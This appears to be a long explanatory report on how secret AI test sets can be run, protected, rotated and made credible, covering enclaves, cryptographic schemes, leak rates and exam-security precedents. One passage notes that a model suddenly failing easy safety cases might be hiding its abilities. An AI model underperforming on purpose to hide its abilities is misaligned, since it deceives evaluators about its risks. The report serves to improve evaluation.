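NVIDIA's newer B200 and B300 systems can run up to eight GPUs together in confidential mode, so one machine can now hold a much larger model than the pilot's. The largest models would still need several machines with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues describe as their next milestone. These connections create a new risk for the developer, because the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model's design.

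Compressing a model to fit in an enclave is a poor substitute for testing the full model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU, and had to store each parameter in only four bits. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. It also produced 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU enclave to be far cheaper, but compression would still be a problem for any score meant to describe the full model.

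In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave publishes the score in a public log, together with hashes of the model, the test cases and the scoring code. A customer who later uses the model in an enclave can check that it is the version that earned the score. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the test on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that readers can decide which attestation to believe. This would make the score more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

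### The 2024 trial

Before the Gemini pilot, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute rehearsed the procedure with nothing secret at stake, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The three organisations used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's test cases.

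Everyone who had to approve the test joined a live call. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%, and reading and approving code took most of the rest. The participants found the technical detail excessive and asked for something as simple as the lock icon that web browsers use to mark a secure connection.

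| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, with public weights | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with private weights |
| Test cases | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Owner of the cloud | Microsoft, which was not a party to the test | Google, the model's developer |
| Attestation services | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's | Google's services signed and verified the report |
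| Developer's code | Open to the evaluator | Partly hidden, and not all of it checked |

The later pilot protected real secrets, but the rehearsal had more independent checks. A test with both would be stronger, though a developer might hesitate to put its weights on a competitor's machines.

Trask and colleagues still consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing power. A trustee could shorten this work by keeping a standard contract and a set of approved programs, so only the model and the test cases changed between runs. In March 2026 the US government's CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, and NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the findings will help it develop voluntary standards.

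### How much an enclave slows a test

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%. They took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it in the pilot, and other measurements vary widely.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used the same type of machine as the pilot. One open model produced 17.7% more text per second without the enclave than with it, and a larger one produced 21.1% more. The enclave increased the wait for the first token by 22% and 28%, respectively. Chrapek (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a smaller performance loss of 4–8% on H100s, which shrank as the machine handled more or longer requests at once.

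The software's settings can matter more than the hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a performance loss on the newer B200 of about 1–3% with a well-configured system and 30–40% with standard software.

Even the larger slowdowns would hardly matter for most tests. A 21% increase in running time would add less than 13 minutes to a run that takes an hour on an ordinary machine. Companies that serve millions of users have more reason to worry about such delays than evaluators who run a few thousand test cases.

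### Calculating with secrets that nobody reveals

Cryptography can avoid the need to trust a chip, but at a much higher cost in computing. Rajore and colleagues included both approaches in TRUCE, their platform for private tests, which supports five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who can see the test cases | Who can see the weights | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator uses the developer's API | Evaluator and developer | Developer | The developer not to train on the cases |
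| Evaluator runs an open model | Evaluator | Everyone | The evaluator to run the test correctly |
| Third party runs the test | Evaluator and third party | Developer and third party | The third party to keep both secrets |
| Enclave runs the test | Evaluator | Developer | The chip and the software in the enclave |
| Multi-party computation | Evaluator | Developer | The cryptography, and both sides to follow the procedure |

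In the last arrangement, each side keeps its secret on its own machine, and the two machines calculate the result together by exchanging numbers that look random. To see the basic idea with addition, suppose the evaluator holds 12, the developer holds 5, and they want to know only the sum. They agree to keep just the last two digits of every result.

1. The evaluator picks 40 at random, sends it to the developer and keeps 72, because 40 + 72 = 112, which ends in 12.
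2. The developer picks 14 at random, sends it to the evaluator and keeps 91, because 14 + 91 = 105, which ends in 05.
3. The evaluator adds 72 and 14 to get 86. The developer adds 40 and 91 to get 131, and keeps 31.
4. They reveal these two totals and add them. The result is 117, which ends in 17, the correct sum.

Neither side can work out the other's number from the random number it receives. In this small example, however, each could find the other's number by subtracting its own from 17. The method can't hide what the agreed result reveals about the inputs, so that result should reveal little about them.

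A language model also needs multiplication and other operations, which take many more exchanges. When Rajore and colleagues repeated their Llama 2 trial with a system called EzPC, each case took 12.3 seconds. The full run would take nearly 18 hours, and the two machines would have to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes of data, or 39 gigabytes per case. On one ordinary machine, the same run would take about four and a half minutes, and switching the GPU to confidential mode would add about three seconds.

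Rajore and colleagues call this overhead "tractable", which is reasonable for a short test of a small model but not for leading models, which are far larger. The developer would also have to reveal the model's architecture, though not its weights. The most efficient systems rely on both sides following the procedure faithfully, but some less efficient ones do not.

### Hashed answers

Some schemes hide only the answers. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposes one for tests of dangerous knowledge, where a published answer key could serve as a manual. Experts write questions and turn each answer into a hash. Other experts then answer the same questions without seeing the original answers, and hash their own. An auditor, who never has to see a readable answer, publishes the questions on which enough experts produced the same hash, along with those hashes. A developer can then hash its model's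 answers and see which ones match.

This hides the answers from anyone who doesn't already know them, but only if they are hard to guess. Suppose the sign-in log has a four-option question asking which account the intruder has taken over, and the published hash begins with 7f3a. Someone who has not even read the log can hash every option. The hashes here are invented:

| Try | Option | Start of hash | Match? |
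|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | jchen | 91c4 | No |
| 2 | asingh | 0be2 | No |
| 3 | tkovacs | d57f | No |
| 4 | mwright | 7f3a | Yes |

The attacker needs at most four tries per question. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hashing method, which can take about a minute per try on one core of an ordinary processor, but that would delay the attacker by only about four minutes per question. Trying every answer to the UK catalogue's 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge would take about ten days on one core, or about 15 hours on 16 cores.

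The original version of the log question, whose answer is "mwright, line 23", is not much safer. The log has 40 lines, so if each line belongs to one account, there are only 40 possible answers, and an attacker could try them all in 40 minutes.

Bricman also has experts combine each answer with its question before hashing it. This stops an attacker from using one table of hashes for every question, but does not help when a question has few possible answers. The scheme suits questions with obscure, exact answers, such as the standard name of a chemical. The wording has to be exact because "line 23, mwright" and "mwright, line 23" have completely different hashes, and a correct answer in the wrong order would be marked wrong.

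Language models make guessing easier. If a model gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts, an attacker can hash all hundred and find out which one is right. Bricman replies that such a model already contains some of the knowledge. That is true, but confirming the right answer is still valuable to the attacker.

Hashmarks do little to keep a test valid, because the developer can read every question. The developer can train on similar questions or pay experts for the answers, as Romer suggested OpenAI could do with FrontierMath. It can also lie about its score, since nobody else has to see the model's answers. Bricman therefore recommends hashmarks only for developers that really want to know what their models can do.

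### Proofs that an answer is correct

A developer can prove that it has a correct answer without publishing the answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented such a system, *P4Bench*, at a 2026 workshop. It publishes the problems, and developers submit zero-knowledge proofs of their models' answers. A zero-knowledge proof gives mathematical evidence that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Anyone can check the proofs, so the public does not have to trust an organiser to mark the test honestly.

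The system uses two kinds of problem whose answers are easy to check, even when they are hard to find. In the first, the model has to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. The second is the discrete logarithm problem. A very small example is finding a number x for which 3ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 4, because 3⁴ is 81, which is 4 × 17 + 13.

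P4Bench hides the answers from the public and from rival developers, so solutions are less likely to spread across the web and into training data. It does not hide the problems. It also needs a simple calculation to check whether an answer is correct, which many useful tests lack. For example, no such calculation could check whether a model had given good advice or refused a dangerous request in the right way.

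The proof covers only the checking of the answer, so by itself it cannot rule out that a company solved a problem with ordinary software and credited its model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes proofs that a particular model, identified by its hash, produced the answers. These proofs can keep the weights secret from the public, but the time and computing power they need grow sharply with the size of the model. The developer also has to see the questions to run the model and make the proof.

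### Leaks, scores and faulty questions

An enclave cannot make a test case secret again if it leaked before the run. The AILuminate prompts suited the pilot partly because no model had processed them, but the people who wrote them still knew their contents. If one of those writers had pasted a prompt into a chatbot, it would have leaked before the enclave's few minutes of protection began.

Cryptography can make the resulting score look more reliable than it is. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) showed that a model could receive a valid certificate for more than 99% accuracy on cases its developer already knew, yet get fewer than 30% of new cases right. The paper's remedy is test cases that are independent of the model and its training data. This is another reason for the developer to freeze its model before anyone draws the cases.

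Scores still leak information from an enclave, so a double-blind test needs a query budget, as any other test does. Developers also still need feedback to fix faults. If AVERI told Google only that "the model gave too much help with cyberattacks", the prompts would stay secret, but Google would have more trouble finding the fault.

An attestation also does not show that the test cases are good. It can prove that a particular program compared a model's answers with a particular key, even if the key is wrong.

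Rajore and colleagues suggest that an independent auditor check a random sample. If only 95% of a large test set is sound, the chance that 100 randomly chosen cases all look sound is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. So if the auditor finds no faults in 100 cases, it is very likely that at least 95% of the set is sound. This works less well for a small library. If 5 of the university group's 100 secret logs have wrong answers and the auditor reads 20, there is about a 32% chance of missing all five. Reading more logs would catch more mistakes but would also expose more of the secret set to the auditor.

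A dishonest owner could still use different cases in the test. Rajore and colleagues point out that if the owner has made a cryptographic commitment to its cases, as a trustee might, an enclave can check that the test uses those cases, without showing them to the developer.

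## Rotating, retiring and replacing test cases

Contracts, enclaves and query budgets make leaks less likely, but each use of a secret test case still carries some risk. A trustee therefore has to assume that every case will eventually stop being secret, and must decide how often to use each one, when to retire it and how to replace it.

### How long a case stays secret

Suppose each exposure has a chance q of leaking the case, and exposures are independent. The chance that the case is still secret after k exposures is

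(1 − q)^k

At q = 2%, this falls to about 50% after 34 exposures, so about half of the cases used that often would have leaked. The result depends heavily on q:

| Chance of a leak per exposure | Exposures until 10% of cases have leaked | Exposures until half have leaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 693 |
| 0.5% | 21 | 138 |
| 2% | 5 | 34 |
| 5% | 2 | 14 |

A trustee that wants at least 90% of its cases to stay secret could use each one only five times at q = 2%. If an enclave cut the risk to 0.1%, the trustee could use each one about 100 times. The value of q for AI tests is unknown, so a trustee would have to start with a guess and revise it as it learned of leaks.

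The formula also treats all exposures as equally risky. *Defining Item Compromise* (Zara, 2006) objects to this assumption in human exams, because one candidate who sells the questions can ruin them, while hundreds of thousands of honest candidates may do no harm. Suppose one developer in ten has a 20% chance of leaking a case each time it receives it, and the others never leak. The average risk is still 2% per exposure. But if the trustee uses each case with only one developer, 90% of the cases will stay secret however often they are used, and nearly all the rest will have leaked after 34 exposures. Finding the careless developer would protect more cases than counting exposures.

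### When cases leak together

One log file can leak a whole set of cases at once. If each of 100 cases leaked independently with probability q = 2%, a run would leak two cases on average and have an 87% chance of leaking at least one. If the developer's server logs either every prompt or none, the average is still two, but 98% of runs leak nothing and 2% leak all 100.

A trustee can limit this loss by dividing its cases into disjoint sets, which have no cases in common, and using only one set per run. The price is a less precise score. For a library of 1,200 cases and a model that gets half of them right:

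| Number of sets | Cases per set, all lost in one leak | Standard error of a score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 12 | 100 | 5.0 points |

With twelve sets, the difference between two models tested on different sets has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so an evaluator could not reliably tell a model with a true rate of 50% from one with 60%.

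Disjoint sets do not always reduce the loss. *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools* (Zhang and Chang, 2005) works out when several pools of exam questions are safer than one large pool from which a computer draws at random. Suppose the trustee draws 100 of its 1,200 cases at random for every run. Five leaked runs will then expose about 423 different cases on average. With twelve fixed sets, five leaks of the same set expose only 100 cases, but leaks of five different sets expose 500. Fixed sets therefore work best when most leaks come from the same few sets. Using one set for everybody each month would help, because a faulty logging tool would then expose only 100 cases that month, however many runs it recorded.

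### Exposure control in human exams

Exam boards have faced this problem since they began offering tests on computers. *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Stocking and Lewis, 1995) explains that with paper exams, they controlled exposure in advance through rules on reusing papers and retaking the exam. A computerised exam that is open almost every day has to reuse questions much more often.

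In 1994 the coaching company Kaplan sent 20 employees to take the computerised GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Each took it once and remembered what they could, and together they collected 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, briefly suspended it and promised to show each question to a smaller share of candidates. Its president said there was no evidence that any results had been affected. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group critical of standardised tests, reports that she later conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage. She was also concerned about how much the Kaplan employees' tests had overlapped.

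The GRE was adaptive, meaning the computer chose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) explains that if the software always picks the most informative question, the same few come up repeatedly. The Sympson-Hetter method, a common remedy, randomly withholds some of the questions the software chooses. Suppose the software would choose a question for 50% of candidates, but the exam board wants no more than 20% to see it. The method shows the question 40% of the times it is chosen, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and otherwise the software tries another question.

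This filter protects popular questions but may not increase the use of neglected ones much, according to *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024). It also does little against organised theft. *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) compared three ways of choosing questions and found that the one that combined the most informative questions with this filter was the most vulnerable. The damage was worst when thieves took the exam soon after a new pool came into use.

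AI tests usually don't limit how often each case is used, because evaluators give every case to every model. Drawing 100 of 1,200 cases at random for each run would cut each case's exposure rate, the share of runs in which it appears, to about 8%.

Another practice from human exams may transfer better. Zara describes programmes that record which questions a candidate has seen and "turn off" those questions if the candidate returns. One national exam programme was gathering evidence that candidates used their first attempt only to study the questions. A trustee could likewise withhold from a developer's new models every case that its earlier models had received. Twelve non-overlapping sets would then last for twelve releases from each developer, as long as the cases did not spread from one developer to another.

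Exam boards also watch for questions that suddenly become easier. Liu, Han and Li (2019), in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, fit a curve to the share of wrong answers on each day t:

π(t) = π₀ × (1 − e^(−e^(βt + α)))

Here π₀ is the share of wrong answers before any leak, and α and β set the timing and speed of the change. If β is clearly below zero, wrong answers are becoming rarer and the software flags the question. The software also estimates when the leak began, so the exam board can recheck scores recorded since then. Liu and colleagues tried this method on data from a real exam that had 2,905 questions and rotated its pool every ten days.

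The method would be harder to use on AI tests. A large exam collects many answers to each question, while a library may test only a few dozen models a year. Newer models also tend to be better, and Zara's definition of a compromised question excludes questions that became easier only because test takers learned more. A trustee would therefore have to look for test cases that became easier more quickly than others of similar difficulty.

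### Making scores from different sets comparable

If one model scores 66% on the January set and another scores 60% on the February set, the second model may be worse, or the February set may be harder. *Evaluating Comparability in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Wang and Kolen, 2001) developed criteria for checking whether scores from different pools mean the same thing. *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions* (Wang et al., 2022) adds that decisions about who passes should be comparable too. In AI safety, the equivalent decision is whether a model has reached a threshold for dangerous ability, and a slightly harder set could put a dangerous model below that threshold.

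The most direct solution is to run all the models on every new set, but testing closed models exposes the cases. Testing 50 closed models would expose each case 50 times, and at q = 2% only about 36% of the cases would still be secret afterwards. Open-weight models running on the trustee's own machines create no exposures, so the trustee could use them to measure the difficulty of a new set before any developer sees it.

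Exam boards often put questions on a common scale of difficulty using item response theory. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the chance of a right answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones, and c is the chance that a very weak test taker guesses correctly. Take a model with θ = 0.5, and questions with a = 1 and c = 0. The model would get about 70% right on a set with difficulty 0, and about 30% on a set with difficulty 1. If the trustee knows the difficulties, it can recognise that both scores reflect the same ability.

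Estimating each case's difficulty is the hard part. A simple measure is the share of models that answer correctly, but that share depends on which models took the test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculates it for two general knowledge benchmarks, using 66 older models for one and 72 newer models for the other, and warns that the two sets of figures are not comparable. Item response theory can separate a case's difficulty from the models' ability, but comparing two sets of results this way requires some models or cases in common. The method also usually assumes that a single ability explains most of the results, which may be false for a library that mixes sign-in logs with pathogen questions.

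The trustee can use cases that appear in both sets to compare scores between them. Suppose the January and February sets have 100 cases each, with 20 in common. An older model gets 50% on both the common cases and the other January cases. A newer model gets 50% on the common cases and 40% on the other February cases. Since the models did equally well on the common cases, the trustee concludes that the other February cases are about ten points harder than the other January cases and adjusts for this. In practice, the trustee would need many models or more common cases, because a score on only 20 cases has a standard error of about 11 points.

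### When the common cases leak

The common cases are also more likely to leak, because they appear in every set. If the trustee tests three models a month, each ordinary case is exposed three times in its month of use, while each common case is exposed 36 times in a year. At q = 2%, about 94% of the ordinary cases would still be secret after that use, but only 48% of the common ones.

A leak of the common cases does more damage than a leak of others. Suppose the newer model has a true rate of 50% but has trained on the common cases. It gets 90% on those and 50% on the other February cases, while the older model got 50% on both parts of the January set. The newer model's raw score would be 58%, eight points too high. But the trustee would conclude that the other February cases were 40 points harder than January's and raise the score to about 90%, which is 40 points too high.

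Human exams have the same difficulty. Zara writes that no exam rotates its pools daily without large numbers of common questions, because writing enough new ones would be impractical. A trustee could reduce the risk by linking the sets in a chain, so that January and February share some cases, February and March share different ones, and no case appears in more than two sets. However, errors build up along the chain. If each link has an independent standard error of two points, a comparison of January with December spans eleven links and has a standard error of about 6.6 points. Before adjusting a model's score, the trustee should also check whether that model does unusually well on the common cases.

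### LiveBench's monthly updates

LiveBench, a public benchmark launched in 2024, relies more on new questions than on secret ones. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe basing many questions on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets. In one task, the model must correct spelling mistakes inserted into the summary of a new paper without changing anything else. Each update replaces about a sixth of the 1,000 questions, mainly the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole test is replaced in about six months. The organisers wait a month before publishing new questions.

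Most of the test is therefore public while it is still in use. If a model's training data runs into March, it could include questions that the organisers published in February and still use in April. When the organisers send the unpublished questions to closed models, they expose those questions to the developers as well.

To keep scores comparable, LiveBench tests every model on its leaderboard on the new questions. White and colleagues planned to keep this affordable by listing only 40–50 models and adding only about 200 questions a month. A later analysis, *Position* (2026), took results for 58 models from the leaderboard. The UK library's version, Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, lets users select a release by date, so two evaluators can make sure they are using the same questions.

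White and colleagues report that model rankings before and after each of the first two updates had a correlation above 0.997. This is weaker evidence of stable rankings than it looks, because most of the test stayed the same: the first update only added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000. The models also ranged from very small to very large, which makes it easier to get the same ranking twice.

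New questions can also contain material from a model's training data. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) argues that using recently published data does not rule this out, so it builds questions from facts that have changed since the model was trained. This method suits tests of factual knowledge, but it would not produce new sign-in logs.

Regular updates also depend on someone continuing to make them. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that supplies some of LiveBench's questions, dates each problem so that evaluators can choose ones newer than a model's training data. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, its latest public release in July 2026 contained problems only up to April 2025, so it had no newer problems for testing models trained on later data. Newer projects use the same approach, including LiveMathematicianBench, which builds multiple-choice questions from recent mathematics papers.

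### PeerBench's rolling renewal

PeerBench, the platform on which contributors write and run their own tests, keeps its tests secret until it retires them. The number of live tests is fixed, so when a new one arrives, the server retires a test that reviews have given zero weight or, if there is none, the oldest test. It then publishes the retired test's questions, the models' replies, the scores and the reviews, and models that arrive later cannot earn points on that test.

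Suppose a similar library holds 1,200 cases, adds 100 a month and tests three closed models a month. Each case would stay in use for a year and be exposed 36 times. At q = 2%, about half of the oldest cases and 30% of the whole library would have leaked at any given time. Adding 200 cases a month instead would halve the time each case stays in use and cut the leaked share of the library to about 17%.

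A new model may have trained on prompts used to test an earlier model. Wohnig and colleagues therefore treat its first score as preliminary until the platform has retired every test in use before the new model arrived. In the example above, this would take a year, by which time the developer might have replaced the model.

Wohnig and colleagues argue that the fairest test would use cases written before the models came out, give them to every model at the same time, and never use them again. PeerBench could approximate this by having developers register for fixed testing dates. But developers would have to wait, contributors would have to supply a full set of good cases for each date, and scores from different dates would be harder to compare. They plan to offer both scheduled and immediate testing and label each score with the kind used, though the prototype favours immediate results.

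### The sealed Olympiad

Cruz and Aji propose a single event instead of a continuous test. The organisers would collect and seal the tasks, developers would submit frozen models, and one team would run all the models under the same rules. Developers would know only the general rules, such as the time limit and answer format, and not even the types of task. The organisers would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks beforehand, then release the tasks and scoring code two to four weeks after the results.

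The main advantage is that a leak during the run comes too late to affect the scores, because every model is already frozen. The risky period is the four to six weeks between sealing the tasks and freezing the models, when a member of the task committee could tell a developer what to expect. Closed models require more trust in the developer, who could change the model behind its interface during the event. Cruz and Aji would report closed models' results separately from those of models that the organisers run themselves.

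The suggested pilot has 5–10 tasks with 100–500 cases each. This could give precise scores on each task, but an overall ranking might depend on which tasks the committee picked. The pilot would take about three to four months from the call for tasks to the end of testing. Nobody has run the event yet, although some of its parts are familiar. TREC, a long-running series of tests for search software, has used surprise topics for years.

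Publishing the whole test after an event lets outsiders find mistakes. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models had made the same number of errors on the original. But a published test can't be reused, so the organisers would need a new one for every event. A model released a month after one event would have to wait for the next, since it could have trained on the published tasks.

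### Release after an embargo

A library in continuous use can get some of the same benefits by publishing its cases after a fixed delay. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should normally publish each question with every model's reply and score. It accepts hidden test sets, access limited to verified researchers, and release after an embargo as ways to limit contamination.

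The paper gives an example of a pattern that such data can reveal but total scores would not. One set of 1,000 puzzles was meant to test simple deduction, for instance by asking what a particular wolf is afraid of. When the researchers grouped puzzles that the same models tended to get right, the groups largely matched the answers, with one group for "sheep", one for "wolf", and one for "mouse" and "cat". Some models may have been favouring certain animals instead of reasoning.

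The length of the embargo matters less than whether the cases are still in use when it ends. A one-year embargo is safe for a set that the trustee retires after six months, but would spoil a set that the trustee planned to use for two years. Starting the embargo at retirement is safer. Verified researchers could look for faults before then, though each case they read would count as another exposure.

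| Scheme | Time in use | When a case becomes public | Comparing models tested at different times | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | About six months | About one month after it enters the test | Organisers rerun the models on each version | Most questions are public while in use |
| PeerBench | Until the server retires it | At retirement | Difficult, because the tests change | A developer may learn cases from testing an earlier model |
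| LLM Olympiad | One event | Two to four weeks after the results | Difficult, because each event has new tasks | Needs a complete new test each time |
| Embargoed release | Set by the trustee | After a fixed delay | Published replies help estimate difficulty | A badly timed release exposes cases still in use |

A shared library could reasonably combine disjoint sets of test cases, PeerBench's rule of publishing cases only when they are retired, and an occasional sealed event for decisions that need stronger evidence.

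### When to retire a case

A trustee could retire a case when any of these things happens:

- It reaches its limit of exposures.
- It leaks to several developers, or to an unknown one. If it leaks to one known developer, the trustee can turn it off for that developer only.
- A reviewer finds a mistake that would change the scores.
- Nearly every current model gets it right, so it no longer separates them.
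- It reaches a fixed age, even if nobody has reported a leak.

If a trustee retires the cases that one model solved and keeps those it failed, the remaining test will make that model look worse than an equally good rival. Wohnig and colleagues make this criticism of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. A trustee can reduce the bias by choosing which cases to retire based on results from many developers' models, or by retiring whole sets by age. The trustee of a safety test may also want to keep some easy cases, because a model that suddenly fails them might be hiding its abilities.

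Replacing test cases takes a lot of work. The coding benchmark in the UK catalogue took about five hours per task. At that rate, replacing 1,200 cases a year would take 6,000 hours, the full-time work of three to four people. Harder cases would take longer, so the number of people available to write cases may limit how often a trustee can rotate its sets.

### Cases too dangerous to publish

The pathogen question has to stay secret even after it is retired. For other tasks that could help attackers, Cruz and Aji suggest delaying release, removing the dangerous details, or first telling the people who can fix the problem. These steps work well for a software flaw, which is much less dangerous once users have installed a fix, but no comparable fix exists for a method of making a pathogen spread more easily.

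The trustee should stop using a dangerous question, such as the one about the pathogen, as soon as it is no longer useful for scoring. Rerunning an outdated sign-in log would do little harm, but rerunning the pathogen question could still leak it to somebody who would misuse it. Cleared reviewers could check the retired questions for mistakes, and the trustee could publish their findings without the questions. The trustee would also need to keep the originals if anyone might later challenge an old score.

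Few people can write these questions, and even fewer should read them, so rotating them frequently would be difficult. It would also create more dangerous material to protect. The trustee would do better to lower q, for example by using an enclave, than to keep replacing the questions.

### Whether generated variants are new

Software can easily generate hundreds of replacement cases from one by changing names, numbers or wording. But a model trained on the original sign-in log would already have learned what to look for in a version with different cities and a different account name.

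White and colleagues make this objection to a version of MATH with changed numbers. They argue that the new problems are no harder and still very similar to what models have probably seen in training. Opoku and Banahene's experiment supports them, since most of the gain from leaked questions carried over to new wordings. *AntiLeakBench* adds that paraphrasing questions with a language model can introduce mistakes and bias.

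Variants also add less precision than their number suggests, because a model that solves one will often solve the rest. Suppose a trustee makes 12 variants of each of 100 cases, and results on variants of the same case have a correlation of 0.8. The effective number of cases is

1,200 / (1 + 11 × 0.8) ≈ 122

The standard error would be about 4.5 points, much closer to that of 100 independent cases than to the 1.4 points for 1,200.

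Generating new cases works better when each one requires fresh reasoning. LiveBench includes logic puzzles for which software creates new clues and works out the answer, so memorizing old solutions does not help. A developer could still train a model on similar puzzles, but the model would have to learn how to solve them.

Before relying on its variants, a trustee could fine-tune an open-weight model on the original cases, then compare how much the model improves on the variants and on independently written cases of the same kind. If it improves much more on the variants, they depend on the same secret as the originals. The trustee should then count each use of a variant as an exposure of the original, and retire the original and all its variants together.

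## What must be public for a secret test to be believed

Keeping test cases from developers also keeps them from outsiders, who then cannot correct the answers, judge what the questions measure, or notice if the holder chose questions to suit a favoured developer. Publishing the cases would allow these checks but spoil the test, so a holder that wants people to believe its scores has to publish other information.

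### Wrong answers

Outsiders can find many mistakes in a public test such as MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint about the test's answer key that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released in December 2026. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key had a different one. The preprint found that the key was wrong on 63 of them.

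Experts working on MMLU-Redux, an earlier correction project, had already found the key wrong for 34 of the 69 questions. Yue and Vance found it wrong for 29 of the other 35 and could not settle the last six. So the key was wrong in all 63 settled cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

One question was about how importing an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key lists both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts only what a country produces.

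Correcting those 61 keys would add about 1.1 points to each of the 12 models' scores without changing their order. The correction would matter more in a comparison with a contaminated model, because a model that has memorised the incorrect keys gets credit for those questions, while one that works out the right answers does not.

Other corrections have changed rankings. In one comparison on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised the faulty questions, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*. Faulty questions matter most when models get nearly everything else right. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that on most of the benchmarks it checked, most of the leading models' errors came from bad questions or wrong answer keys. On one benchmark, models averaged 56.2 errors before the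 clean-up and 9.9 after.

Secret tests contain the same kinds of mistake as public ones, and fewer people can point them out. Mistakes are especially likely in very difficult questions. The research organisation FutureHouse found wrong or misleading answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question.

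Public inspection can also be slow, because publishing a test lets outsiders look for mistakes but doesn't ensure that anyone will. *Broken Benchmark MMLU*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists faults that the maker of a video channel had noticed in MMLU, including questions with missing context. One reader guessed that 1–2% of the answer keys were wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, later estimated that 6.49% of the questions contained errors. Yue and Vance were still finding new errors six years after MMLU came out.

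A trustee could use Yue and Vance's method without publishing anything, since it already has the questions, the key and the replies of every model it has tested. But the method would have missed 60% of the known errors in the comparison, because the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected.

It would also miss any mistake the models share with the author. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes a search for a particular kind of limit in companies' loan terms. For each of 60 sampled company filings with loan documents attached, all four automated answers were that no such limit existed. Two leading models then read the filings in full and found such a limit in 11 of them.

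### Cases chosen to suit one developer

A holder can favour a developer even if every question is sound and every answer is correct. Suppose it has written 120 cases and tried them on two equally good models, A and B:

- Both models solve 42 cases.
- Only A solves another 30.
- Only B solves a different 30.
- Neither solves the remaining 18.

If models A and B each solve 72 of 120 secret test cases, both score 60%. If the holder of the test then drops 20 cases that only B solves, A scores 72% on the remaining 100 and B scores 52%. An auditor who read all 100 would find nothing wrong with them. To detect the favouritism, the auditor would need to know which cases the holder left out and when it made that choice.

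### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public. They define the content as the questions and answers, the rule for marking replies right or wrong, and the formula that turns the results into a score. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The university group could explain which kinds of attack the sign-in logs include and why. It could also report whether models that score well on the logs are better at investigating real break-ins.

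The main precedent is the SAT, whose current questions are secret. The College Board publishes detailed specifications, its reasons for testing each skill, and studies of how well scores predict college grades for different demographic groups. Outside specialists monitor how individual questions perform. A university can therefore judge whether the SAT is useful without reading the questions.

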